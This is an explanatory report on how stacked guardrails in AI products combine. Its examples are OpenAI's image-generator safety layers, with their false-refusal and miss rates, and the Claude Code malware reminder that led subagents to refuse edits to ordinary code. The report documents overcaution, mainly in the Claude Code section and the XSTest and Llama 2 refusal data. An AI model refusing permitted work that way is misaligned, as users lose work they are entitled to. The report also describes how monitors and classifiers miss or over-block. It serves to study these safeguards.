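# Unintended interactions among stacked guardrails in AI products

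## The safety layers in an AI product and how their errors combine

Guardrails are mechanisms that limit what an AI product says or does. A product built on a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually has several. The developer writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The company that made the model has trained it to decline certain requests. Separate programs check the model's inputs and outputs. If the product can take actions, such as sending email, running code or spending money, further rules limit them. Each guardrail is a layer, and all the layers that act on the same request form a stack.

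Different teams, often at different companies, build these layers and usually test them one at a time. Users encounter them all at once, and the combination can malfunction even when nobody is attacking it.

### One request, five layers

Suppose a garden shop runs a chat assistant that answers questions and places orders. A customer with wasps under the deck makes a harmless request. She asks the assistant what kills them and wants it to order the product.

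The system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation to instruct the model. The shop's system prompt tells the model to be friendly, recommend only what is in stock and give no advice on poisons. A developer can use the system prompt to forbid a subject, prescribe wording or set a tone, but it cannot block anything by itself and works only as far as the model follows it. The developer also has to write it before knowing what anyone will ask. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that when instructions conflict, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Under this ranking, a customer who asks about poison does not override the shop's instruction to avoid the subject.

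The customer's message also goes to an input classifier, a separate model that labels it as allowed or not. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such checks, sorts them by whether they judge single words, a whole message or reply, or a whole conversation. A word-level check may flag "kills", while one that reads the full message can also take "wasps" into account. Microsoft advises developers to mark which parts of the text come from the system, the user and the assistant, because its filters perform better when they can tell these apart.

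When the classifier flags something, the product usually blocks it. Microsoft, whose Foundry service lets companies build products on ready-made models, also offers a milder setting for models that labels the text and lets it through. A product can also send the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In Foundry, Microsoft supplies the classifiers and the customer (here the garden shop) chooses how strict they are, but the customer needs Microsoft's approval to switch them off for models Microsoft sells directly. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, describes two options for the input check, which developers can run before the model starts or alongside it. Running both at once is faster, but the model may already have begun work when the check trips.

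The model itself receives the most context, including the system prompt, the message, the earlier conversation and whatever its tools have returned. It also has the widest choice of responses, since it can refuse, answer in part, ask a question or add a warning. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. The shop can try to steer this behavior through the system prompt, but only someone who can retrain the model can change the training itself. Developers judge the training by whether the model handles unsafe requests safely and whether it avoids refusing harmless ones unnecessarily, and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports gains in both. If all goes well, the model now recommends a spray and tells the customer to keep the dog indoors.

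Then it proposes to order one can. This triggers the tool restriction, a rule or check on the actions an AI agent may take (an agent is a model that acts through software tools as well as writing text). The check receives the proposed action with its details, such as product, quantity and address, and perhaps little else; OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to give a separate reviewer only the context it needs. The check can allow the order, reject it or hold it for a person to decide. When OpenAI's software holds an order, it records the order without placing it, saves its state, and resumes the same run after the decision. By default, OpenAI's guardrails library rejects a forbidden action but lets the agent carry on and explain the problem to the user, though a developer can set it to halt everything. The developer maintains this layer separately for each tool.

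The output classifier comes last and checks the finished reply before the customer gets it. It can block the reply or cut parts out, and it adds delay because it can't start until the reply is finished. The vendor and the developer share its upkeep as they do for the input classifier. A reply that names an insecticide and the amount to use may look worse alone than next to a question about wasps. A reply can also look better alone than next to the request, so Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate input and output classifiers with a single one that evaluates the reply together with the request.

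*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an experiment with a filter placed around a language model, lists four ways a request can end: blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. The first three look the same to the customer with the wasps, who gets no answer in any of them.

### Why products use several

Every safety layer makes two kinds of error. A wrong block, or false positive, stops a harmless request or action, while a miss, or false negative, lets a harmful one through. Wang and colleagues measure wrong blocks as the share of ordinary queries that a guardrail flags or blocks, and misses as the share of harmful attempts that it classifies as safe. Making a classifier stricter usually reduces misses but increases wrong blocks.

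No layer is reliable enough to stand alone. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that developers are turning to "defence-in-depth", which means using several safeguards together so that the failure of one does less damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses the same phrase for the company's safeguards, from research to public release. A later edition of the international report, as described in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, uses the common comparison to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hole in one tends to lie over solid cheese in the next.

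An input filter can greatly reduce the number of harmful prompts that get answered. In the Jev experiment, the model alone answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful (73.2%). With the filter in front, that number fell to 17 (2.4%). The filter also blocked 24 harmless prompts from a test set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. The model alone appeared to refuse three prompts from that set, but one of these was an ordinary answer that a keyword detector had mistaken for a refusal.

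The extra layer served its purpose, but it also accounted for most of the wrong blocks on safe questions. How fast wrong blocks increase as a developer adds layers depends on how the layers connect.

### Two ways of connecting layers

In the commonest arrangement any layer may block. A harmless request gets through only if every layer passes it. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the shares of harmless requests that each layer wrongly blocks. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one layer on a request makes a mistake by the next neither more nor less likely, the stack as a whole wrongly blocks

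1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

Harm passes only if every layer misses it. With m₁, m₂ and so on for the shares of harmful requests that each layer misses, and independence again, the share that gets past the whole stack is

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

If five layers each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests and miss 20% of harmful ones, their combined error rates depend on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, the stack wrongly blocks 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of harmless requests and misses 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of harmful ones. If all five layers err on exactly the same requests, the rates stay at 2% and 20%, and four of the layers have no effect. Real stacks fall somewhere in between, since layers tend to err on some of the same requests.

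The two kinds of error can combine differently, though. Designers want layers whose misses are independent and whose wrong blocks coincide, so that the stack lets through 0.032% of harmful requests and blocks 2% of harmless ones. If instead the misses coincide and the wrong blocks are independent, the stack lets through 20% of harmful requests and blocks 9.6% of harmless ones. A developer who had only tested each layer separately could not tell which of these two stacks they had built.

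In the other arrangement, a second layer must confirm the first, so the stack blocks only what both flag. The rate of wrong blocks falls to f₁ × f₂, but the miss rate rises to 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂), because a harmful request gets through if either layer misses it. Two layers with the same error rates as before would wrongly block 0.04% and miss 36%.

Percentages hide how rare harmful requests usually are. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

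| Arrangement | Harmless requests blocked, of 9,990 | Harmful requests let through, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 200 | 2 |
| Five layers, any may block, independent errors | 960 | 0.003 |
| Five layers, any may block, coinciding errors | 200 | 2 |
| Two layers, second must confirm, independent errors | 4 | 3.6 |

With five independent layers, about 970 requests are blocked, of which 10 are harmful, or roughly one in 97. Compared with a single layer, the stack blocks two more harmful requests and 760 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the two requests would have caused. Almost anyone would accept the extra refusals if the two requests sought help with a biological weapon, but hardly anyone would if they asked for a rude limerick.

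Anthropic's current system is a practical example of confirmation. A first check, which uses the model's internal activity and takes little compute, screens every exchange. It flags about 5.5% of them, according to the United Nations University (UNU). The system sends these to a stronger classifier, whereas its predecessor might have refused them. Over a month of traffic, the current system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, while its predecessor had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

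Anthropic reports that misses fell, although the formula predicts a rise. One reason is that a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the designers could make that stage far more sensitive than a layer that blocks on its own. The second stage also had better information than the old classifiers, because it examines both the request and the reply. And according to UNU, the final decision is a weighted score, 55% from the first check and 45% from the second, rather than a strict requirement that both agree. Mixed designs like this are sensible. The Jev filter, for example, blocks a request immediately if it scores as very harmful. If the score is middling, the filter lets the model answer and then checks the reply.

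Both formulas also assume that adding a layer doesn't change how the other layers work. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, using 100 harmless prompts and seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Each layer on its own led to refusals of between 8% and 39% of the prompts. Across these single-layer tests, 60 prompts were refused at least once, while the formula for independent errors gives 81. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own.

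Two of the layers explain this result because they change the model's input as well as allowing or blocking requests. One adds a cautionary system prompt. The other replaces the request with several slightly garbled copies and follows the majority of the answers. Together, they produced refusals that neither produced alone, and other checks then evaluated altered material. The 83% figure should not be applied to current products, since the model is old and weak and refused 8 of the 100 requests even with no added layer. But the same mechanism can arise wherever one layer rewrites what another receives, and adding up the results of single-layer tests would not reveal it.

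### Four kinds of trouble

Stacked guardrails fail by accident in a few recurring ways. The first is conflicting instructions. The garden shop's system prompt might tell the model always to recommend a product and never to discuss poisons, which leaves it no good answer to a question about wasps. OpenAI's ranking resolves conflicts between the developer and the user, but not between two instructions from the same developer. It also doesn't apply when a classifier blocks a reply that the system prompt asked for.

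Gaps between layers are harder to notice, because nothing visibly fails. Microsoft warns that in Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent fully overrides the guardrail of the underlying model. If one team sets up careful checks on a model and another team builds an agent on it with a guardrail that leaves out tool calls, nothing scans the tool calls. OpenAI's developer kit has similar boundaries. Input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer, and tool checks only on the tools the developer attached them to. If the shop's assistant starts a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task, to compare suppliers and report back, neither the input check nor the output check covers what passes between the two. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that takes the consequential action.

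The wrong blocks that add up in the arithmetic above also affect real users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before that model's release, lists trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse as layers against cyberattacks, along with monitors that can stop the model's own unauthorized actions. The company acknowledges that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity and long-running agent tasks. The effect of a wrong block depends on how the model is being used. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If another company's software is calling the model directly, the task stops.

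Finally, stacks become hard to change because each layer's settings come to depend on the others. Anthropic can use an oversensitive first check only because a second one follows. If someone removed the second check to save money and let the first block exchanges on its own, refusals would rise from 0.05% of harmless queries to roughly 5.5% of all exchanges, about a hundred times as many. Changes are even harder when different parties control different layers. The garden shop's developer can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon and loosen a classifier within the vendor's limits, but can't change the refusal training. A strict instruction about insecticides, added because last year's model was too permissive, may make this year's more cautious model refuse to sell wasp spray at all, and by then the person who knew why the instruction was added may have left.

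## What an extra layer of refusals prevented and cost in OpenAI's image generator

In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator's safeguards. A system card is a company's report on a model's tests and protections. OpenAI ran the same tests with and without one of the safety layers, so the results show both what that layer prevented and its drawbacks.

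### Three places to stop a picture

Suppose a teacher asks ChatGPT for a picture of a medieval battle for a history lesson. The chat model processes the request first and either starts the image tool or, because of its refusal training, declines. If it declines, the later checks have no picture to examine. If it starts the tool, text and image classifiers check the prompt and any picture the teacher uploaded, and can stop the generation. Once the picture is finished, further checks can block it before it reaches the teacher. At this stage OpenAI uses classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a "reasoning monitor", a separate model that it trained to apply its content policies to text and images.

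Any of the three layers can block a request, so wrong blocks accumulate as the earlier formula describes. The chat model has only the request and the conversation, so it has to predict how bloody the image will be, whereas the monitor can check the image itself.

OpenAI tested the stack by red-teaming, which means having people try to make a system misbehave. It turned thousands of the outside testers' conversations into an automated test that checked whether the system produced a picture that broke OpenAI's policies and whether it refused a request that the policies permit. With only prompt blocking and output blocking switched on, 95.5% of results did not break the policies, and 94.1% of permitted requests were not refused. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the first figure to 97.1% and lowered the second to 85.6%.

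The chat model's refusals reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, a drop of a little over a third. They also raised the share of permitted requests that were wrongly blocked from 5.9% to 14.4%, almost two and a half times the earlier rate. Out of every 1,000 permitted requests, the two blocking layers let 941 through, and the chat model refused 85 of those, or about 9%.

The chat model may also have refused some of the 59 requests that the other layers blocked, but the published scores don't show how many. Its own rate of wrong refusals was therefore between 8.5%, if it refused none of them, and 14.4%, if it refused all of them.

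The extra layer raised wrong refusals by 8.5 percentage points and cut unsafe pictures by 1.6 points, but these percentages have different denominators, so their ratio of about five to one isn't the number of wrong refusals per unsafe picture prevented. Wrong refusals can only occur among permitted requests, while unsafe pictures come mostly from forbidden ones, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of each the test contained. If the unsafe rate applies to forbidden requests alone, then with 1,000 requests of each kind, the extra layer would prevent 16 unsafe pictures and wrongly refuse 85 requests. With 100 forbidden requests and 1,900 permitted ones, it would prevent one or two unsafe pictures and wrongly refuse about 160 requests.

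The scores also count every unsafe picture alike, whether it is a sexual image of a real person or a tasteless cartoon.

### Difficult requests and ordinary ones

Red-teamers deliberately write requests that are forbidden or close to it, so 14.4% is not the share of ordinary requests that ChatGPT wrongly refused. OpenAI ran two further tests. One used thousands of machine-written conversations that probed each part of its policies. The other used text prompts meant to reflect what people ask for across the safety categories.

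| Test | Unsafe results, without and with chat-model refusals | Wrong blocks, without and with chat-model refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 4.5%, 2.9% | 5.9%, 14.4% |
| Machine-written conversations | 3.1%, 2.5% | 10.1%, 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1%, 6.8% | 0.4%, 0.7% |

The extra layer made little difference on the realistic prompts. Unsafe results fell by 0.3 percentage points, and wrong blocks rose by the same amount. OpenAI gives no sample size or margin of error, so both changes could be noise. The unsafe rate of about 7% comes from prompts on sensitive subjects, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT pictures in general broke the rules.

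The three tests suggest that most users would hardly have noticed the extra layer, but people whose legitimate work lies close to a forbidden subject would have noticed it often. The results by subject support this. In OpenAI's 1,266 human red-teaming examples concerning violent, abusive or hateful pictures, adding the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8%, the largest improvement in any category. It also raised the share of permitted requests wrongly blocked from 8.3% to 20.5%. In the 364 examples concerning erotic content, unsafe results fell only from 2.9% to 2.1%, and wrong blocks rose from 8.8% to 11.6%.

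OpenAI's policy on violence depends heavily on context, which may explain the difference. The company generally allows violence in artistic and fictional images, and hateful symbols in educational or critical ones. It acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw and says it chose a more permissive one than for DALL·E, its earlier line of image generators. A chat model trained to be wary of violent requests in general could easily refuse what the newer image policy allows. OpenAI doesn't give a cause, but if this is the explanation, the two layers were applying different rules to the same request.

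The realistic test used only text prompts, so it left out people who upload a photograph to edit. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children, which it identified with a classifier set to label doubtful cases as children. In testing, the classifier correctly identified 97% of 1,113 realistic pictures of children but only 77.6% of 919 realistic pictures of adults, putting about 206 adults in another category. A young-looking adult who wanted a new background for a portrait could therefore be wrongly blocked, and the 0.7% figure doesn't include such blocks. Most people would probably accept these errors to protect children, but they are still a drawback of the stack.

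### Gemini's pictures of people

OpenAI's two scores would also both overlook a picture that is permitted and delivered but wrong. Google had that problem a year earlier, in February 2024, with its assistant Gemini. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War, for instance, got pictures that included Black and Asian people in German uniform. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at the company, explained what had happened in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.*

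According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was inappropriate. Over time the model had also come to refuse far more than Google intended, including harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive. As a result, some users got pictures of the wrong people and others got no picture. Raghavan did not claim that either fault caused the other, but both came from efforts to avoid giving offense, and they damaged the same feature at the same time. A test that counted refusals would have detected the excessive refusals but not the misplaced variety.

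In 2025, OpenAI tested whether its GPT-4o image generator varied people's appearance when it shouldn't. It used prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the people's appearance is known from history, and checked whether the pictures matched. They matched 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

### The redesign in 2026

OpenAI has since rebuilt much of the stack. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) no longer lists the chat model's refusals as a layer. Safety classifiers now screen each request before it reaches the image model, a stage OpenAI calls "upstream refusals". The chat model presumably still declines some requests, but OpenAI doesn't measure how many. The reasoning monitor, which used to check only finished pictures, now also checks the text and images that go into the image tool.

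OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes another change to the upstream stage, in which language models that check requests against policy replaced the special-purpose text classifiers. OpenAI also lists a check that analyzes the prompt and any uploaded picture together to catch malicious edits. An ordinary photograph of a neighbor and the words "put this person in handcuffs" may each look harmless until they are checked together.

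| Stage | GPT-4o, March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the image tool | Refusal by the chat model | Safety classifiers | Policy checks by a language model |
| Input to the image tool | Text and image classifiers | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor, with joint analysis of prompt and picture |
| Finished picture | Child-abuse classifiers and reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |

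Using one monitor for both input and output makes the two checks less likely to follow different rules, but it may also mean that both make the same errors on a subject.

For Images 2.0, OpenAI tested the stack with 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. In the standard mode, an automatic grader found that 685 of the resulting pictures broke its policies. The image check caught 598 of them, and the prompt check caught 60 of the remaining 87. That left 27 unsafe pictures, or 0.9% of the total, compared with 2.8% for the image check alone. If the two checks made mistakes independently, both would have missed about 20 pictures, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. The prompt check removed more than two-thirds of the unsafe pictures that the image check missed, a larger share than the chat model's refusals had removed in 2025. However, the tests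 differ too much for a strict comparison, and this time OpenAI published no matching figure for permitted requests.

Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. It made unsafe pictures in 464 of 6,944 attempts, or 6.7%, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. But the prompt and image checks together caught only 87.5% of those pictures, compared with 96.1% in the standard mode. As a result, unsafe pictures got past all the safeguards in nearly the same share of attempts, 0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in standard mode.

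A likely reason is that the thinking mode had already dealt with the most blatant requests, so the unsafe pictures it still made were harder to recognize. OpenAI didn't test this explanation. The same checks performed quite differently once the model in front of them changed, so a developer who improves one layer can't assume that the next will keep catching the same share.

OpenAI reports results for two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare. Sunburst's stack let an unsafe picture through on 1.09% of adversarial prompts and Flare's on 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. None of these differences is statistically significant. The Images 2.0 system card had reported a lower rate for that model, 0.9%, so results from the two tests can't be compared directly.

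### The missing figure for wrong blocks

Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card reports how often the checks blocked something they should have allowed. For Images 2.0, OpenAI's overall score is "safe output", which counts both harmless pictures and unsafe pictures that the checks caught. More than 99% of outputs met this standard in both modes, but a stack that blocked every request would have scored 100%. The grader found 2,427 pictures acceptable in the standard mode, and OpenAI could have given a partial estimate of wrong blocks by reporting how many of those pictures the checks would have blocked.

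The results for Images 2.5 report safe pictures and blocked requests separately. On hate-related prompts, the share that ended in a safe picture rose from 82.7% with Images 2.0 to 87.7% with Sunburst, while the share blocked fell from 16.9% to 11.9%. The share that ended in an unsafe picture stayed at 0.36%, so users got more pictures with no measured loss of safety. Sunburst may draw tamer pictures, or the older stack may have been blocking harmless ones. OpenAI marks a higher share as better for both safe pictures and blocks, but with so few unsafe pictures, one share can hardly rise unless the other falls.

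OpenAI released the next version on November 4 and lists a separate system card for it in *Deployment safety*, its index of such reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, Codex and outside developers' products. At that volume, wrongly blocking one request in a thousand would affect about 4 million requests a week.

OpenAI comes closest to reporting wrongly blocked images in its account of biological risk. Before releasing Images 2.0, it asked a bioweapons expert to review pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert judged a few accurate enough to be potentially useful. OpenAI then wrote a biology policy for images and had the reasoning monitor apply it to every input and output. It says the monitor's precision, meaning the share of flagged pictures that break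 the policy, is comparable to that of its text systems, but gives no number. When OpenAI later tested Images 2.5, neither model reached its threshold for high biological risk, but the company kept the extra layer as a precaution.

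## The malware reminder that stopped Claude Code from editing ordinary code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. It reads and edits the files of a software project on a programmer's instructions, and it can start subagents to share the work. In April 2026, users reported that some of these subagents were reading ordinary code and then refusing to change it. These refusals could happen with any file, whereas the wrong refusals in OpenAI's image generator had clustered around sensitive subjects such as violence. The most likely cause was one badly worded safety instruction.

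Claude opens files through the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its actions. In April the harness attached a reminder to every file it passed back. According to a commenter on Hacker News, the reminder asked Claude to consider whether the file was malware and encouraged it to analyze any malware it found. The next sentence was "But you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code."

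Anthropic presumably meant malicious code. Most people would carry the condition over from the earlier sentences, but the instruction itself doesn't state it, and "the code" could equally mean any file Claude has read.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to add a date check to a hotel's booking form. The main agent hands the job to a subagent, which reads the form's code and receives the reminder along with it. The subagent correctly decides that the code isn't malware. It still applies the reminder's last sentence, and reports that it may analyze the form but not edit it.

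### Why subagents were more likely to refuse

In a main session, Claude has the programmer's request and often a long conversation about the project, so a ban on all editing would make no sense. A subagent starts with little more than a description of its task. *Claude Code system prompts* (2026), which the software company Piebald extracts from each release, lists the general-purpose subagent's prompt at 285 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the malware reminder at 87. After reading four files, the subagent would have received more text from the repeated reminder than from that prompt.

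The reminder also carried unusual authority. Piebald lists another reminder that has Claude treat anything in the same kind of tag as an instruction from the harness. In GitHub issue 49363, the most detailed public bug report on the problem, the main agent asked a subagent why it had stopped. Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a blog post on the April complaints, quotes the subagent as replying that "harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions". That principle is generally reasonable, since a user shouldn't be able to cancel a safety rule by asking, but here it led the subagent to let a misreading of the reminder override a clear request.

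A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behavior. But the explanation fits the reminder's wording, and Rentier Digital describes a second bug report in which Claude split the reminder into two rules, one to check for malware and one not to modify any code.

### How common the refusals were

The user who filed issue 49363 ran five subagents in parallel on one open-source project. All five had the same model, harness and prompt, but three refused and two finished the work. The user estimated the refusal rate at 40 to 60%.

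This sample comes from one person. Three refusals in five attempts are compatible with a true refusal rate from about 15% to 95%, and that range assumes the attempts were independent, although they were part of the same job. Even the lower of the user's own figures, 40%, would make parallel work unreliable, because all five subagents would finish in only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of jobs.

Repetition may have made the problem worse. A guardrail that acts on every file can wrongly block work at each one, so the risk adds up as it does when several guardrails can each block a request. If a subagent had a 13% chance of misreading the reminder at each file, and the chances were independent, about half of all subagents would have refused by the fifth file. Nobody has measured the rate per file, but a misreading that is rare in a short test could become common in real work.

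Other users described similar trouble in *Regression*, a Hacker News thread about the issue. A developer using Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, reported that the agent spent time checking each file, confirmed that the code was harmless, and then quit. The developer's company paid for every such session. Another participant found a simple workaround: telling Claude that the code wasn't malware. This requires someone to watch the session, which people largely use subagents to avoid.

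A third report may not have involved Claude Code's reminder at all. cfcf14, a Hacker News commenter at a financial firm, wrote that the firm had temporarily blocked Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's new model, in its programming software because the model spent so much effort on malware concerns. The commenter suspected a change in the model itself. Anthropic had also introduced new cybersecurity safeguards with Opus 4.7, so some refusals that month came from other layers.

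The reminder wasted tokens even when it didn't lead to a refusal. Rentier Digital cites a user who recorded traffic for 32 days and counted 10,040 reminders, none of them attached to actual malware. The post's estimate of the waste is about 5.3 million tokens a month. At 87 tokens each, the reminders alone would total under 0.9 million, so most of that estimate must come from something else, perhaps the reasoning that the reminders triggered or a longer version of the text. The data also come from one developer's clean projects, so they don't show how the reminder performed on malicious ones.

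### A new model and an old instruction

Anthropic had already closed an earlier report of the problem, issue 47027, as fixed in version 2.1.92. The new complaint concerned version 2.1.111, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to April 16. That release added a new effort setting for Opus 4.7, which came out the same day. If a user updated Claude Code and switched to Opus 4.7 at the same time, either could have caused a change in behavior.

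Rentier Digital blames the model. Anthropic had advertised that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally and is less inclined to extend an instruction from one item to another. An older model might have read the missing "if" into the reminder, but Opus 4.7 took the sentence as written. On this view, Anthropic's improvement to the model broke a reminder that nobody had changed.

The argument is plausible but incomplete. The earlier bug report predates Opus 4.7, and a commenter replying to cfcf14 noticed the same preoccupation with malware in Opus 4.6. Two of the five subagents in the main report also finished their work on the same model as the other three. More literal reading may have made the misunderstanding more frequent, but it evidently happened before Opus 4.7.

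Anthropic said little in public. The commenter who had seen the problem in Opus 4.6 said that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, was surprised to hear of it. The release notes for versions 2.1.105 to 2.1.114 don't mention the reminder, and Piebald still found it in 2.1.114. Anthropic removed it on May 1. According to the notes for version 2.1.126, as reproduced by the newsletter Matins (2026), the reminder could cause "legacy models" to refuse requests without good reason or remark that a file was not malware.

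That confirms the reminder could cause wrong blocks. But "legacy models" is an odd description, since the loudest complaints were about the newest model. Anthropic may have fixed the problem for Opus 4.7 another way before May, or it may have disagreed with users about which models were affected. The note gives no refusal rates, so it doesn't settle the question.

Anthropic had a similar problem with an instruction unrelated to safety. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to give shorter answers. It later found that the line, combined with other prompt changes, had made Claude's coding worse, and withdrew it after four days.

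### Did the reminder duplicate other safeguards?

The user who filed the issue argued that the reminder was unnecessary because Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse to write malware. Claude Code also had other protections against the same harm. *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, by the programmer Mario Zechner (2025), compares two versions of the main system prompt, both of which told Claude to refuse help with code that "may be used maliciously". Piebald's list for April 2026 still includes a passage on malicious activities. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes another layer, classifiers that block some cybersecurity work.

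So at least three other layers dealt with malware. They didn't all follow the same rule, though. By April, the passage in the main prompt allowed help with authorized security testing, defensive work and education. The reminder made no such exceptions. A tester with permission to adapt an attack program could have satisfied the main prompt and still run into the reminder, even if Claude had read it exactly as Anthropic intended. (Contradictions of this kind turn up throughout the prompts of coding agents.)

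The reminder could still help when a harmless-sounding request involves malware. For example, someone might ask Claude to make uploads more reliable in a program that steals passwords. Claude learns what the program does only when it reads the file, and a reminder at that moment could prompt it to reconsider. By then, the instruction in the main prompt may be hundreds of pages back. Anthropic can also add a reminder in a day, while changing refusal training takes much longer.

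That benefit was real only if Claude would have made more malicious edits without the reminder. A fair test would run Claude on both harmless projects and actual malware, with and without the reminder, and count how often it refused harmless edits and how often it made malicious ones. Anthropic removed the reminder, which suggests that it considered the remaining safeguards sufficient, at least for current models, but it reported no such test in the release note.

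### Earlier evidence from Llama 2

Researchers had run this kind of comparison on an older model, Llama 2. Meta released this family of open models in 2023 with a default system prompt that included instructions to be helpful but avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe questions for contrast.

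| Llama 2's answers to 250 safe questions | With the default prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused completely | 38.0% | 14.0% |
| Refused in part | 21.6% | 15.6% |

Removing a paragraph of safety advice cut complete refusals from 95 questions to 35, and the remaining refusals came from the model's training. The model still refused nearly all the unsafe questions, so on this test the advice added little protection beyond that training.

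The result was different for a Mistral model with much lighter safety training. A safety prompt made it refuse more unsafe questions as well as more safe ones. Whether safety text in a prompt is redundant therefore depends on the model.

Meta reached a similar conclusion about Llama 2. In August 2023, after complaints about false refusals, it recommended against using the system prompt by default and kept it only as an example. In explaining the change, Meta mentioned overly broad instructions to be cautious.

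In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), Zheng, Yin and colleagues investigated why such prompts have this effect. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with similar wording and gave them to eight open models, with and without safety prompts. They then examined each model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes from the text, just before it began to answer.

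The researchers found that safety prompts shifted the models' internal states in a similar direction for harmful and harmless questions, toward states in which the model was more likely to refuse. Those internal states already separated the two kinds of question without a prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably improve the separation.

The researchers described refusal with a standard statistical model. If z is a simplified version of the internal state, the chance of a refusal is

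P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

where w is the direction along which refusals become more likely and b is a constant. A safety prompt changes z, and any movement along w raises the chance of refusal, whether or not the question is harmful.

The effect is largest for borderline questions. Suppose a prompt adds 2 to w·z + b. The model's refusal rate then rises from 1% to about 7% for one question, and from 10% to 45% for a more borderline one. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a developer who tests a safety prompt on everyday questions can easily underestimate its effect on people whose work involves dangerous-sounding words.

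Both studies tested older chat models on single questions. Neither measured what happens when an agent receives the same warning dozens of times in one task, and nor did Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose layers included a cautionary system prompt. The Claude Code reports are the closest thing to evidence on that, but they come from users who noticed a fault, so we can't use them to reliably estimate how often it occurs.

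### Three possible repairs

Developers suggested three main kinds of fix for the reminder. The simplest was to add the missing condition. Rentier Digital proposed telling Claude to refuse if the file appears to be malware and otherwise to proceed normally. This would have removed the ambiguity and kept the protection, but it would also have kept the repeated checking, the cost and some of the stray remarks about malware. If the effect that Zheng and colleagues found extends to coding agents, even a well-worded warning might have made Claude somewhat more reluctant.

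A commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested separating the malware check from the coding work. The harness could have Claude assess a file and, if Claude judged it harmless, return the conversation to the point before the question, so that warnings never accumulated in the agent's context. A separate classifier could also check the files. Either method would still use computing time on every file, and the check would need to include enough of the project to show the file's purpose, since a file that sends data to a server may be part of a backup program or a spying tool.

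The third option was to delete the reminder. Some users considered doing this themselves, either by altering their copy of Claude Code or by filtering the reminder out before it reached the model. People who relied on Anthropic's hosted agents couldn't do either and had to wait for the company to act.

Anthropic deleted the reminder and later removed other instructions too. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* reports that Cherny's team removes instructions as models improve, reasoning that products built for weaker models hold back stronger ones. The XSTest results support that policy for Llama 2, where training already provided most of the safety. They also suggest checking the unsafe cases before each deletion, because Mistral's model needed the text that Llama 2 could do without.

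Anthropic has also changed how a main agent responds when a safeguard stops one of its subagents. Since November 6, according to the changelog (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Code has instructed the main agent to retry with a narrower request or inform the user, instead of doing the work itself. That makes sense when the safeguard was right to step in. But after a mistaken block like the one in April, the user would get a report and an unedited file unless the retry succeeded.

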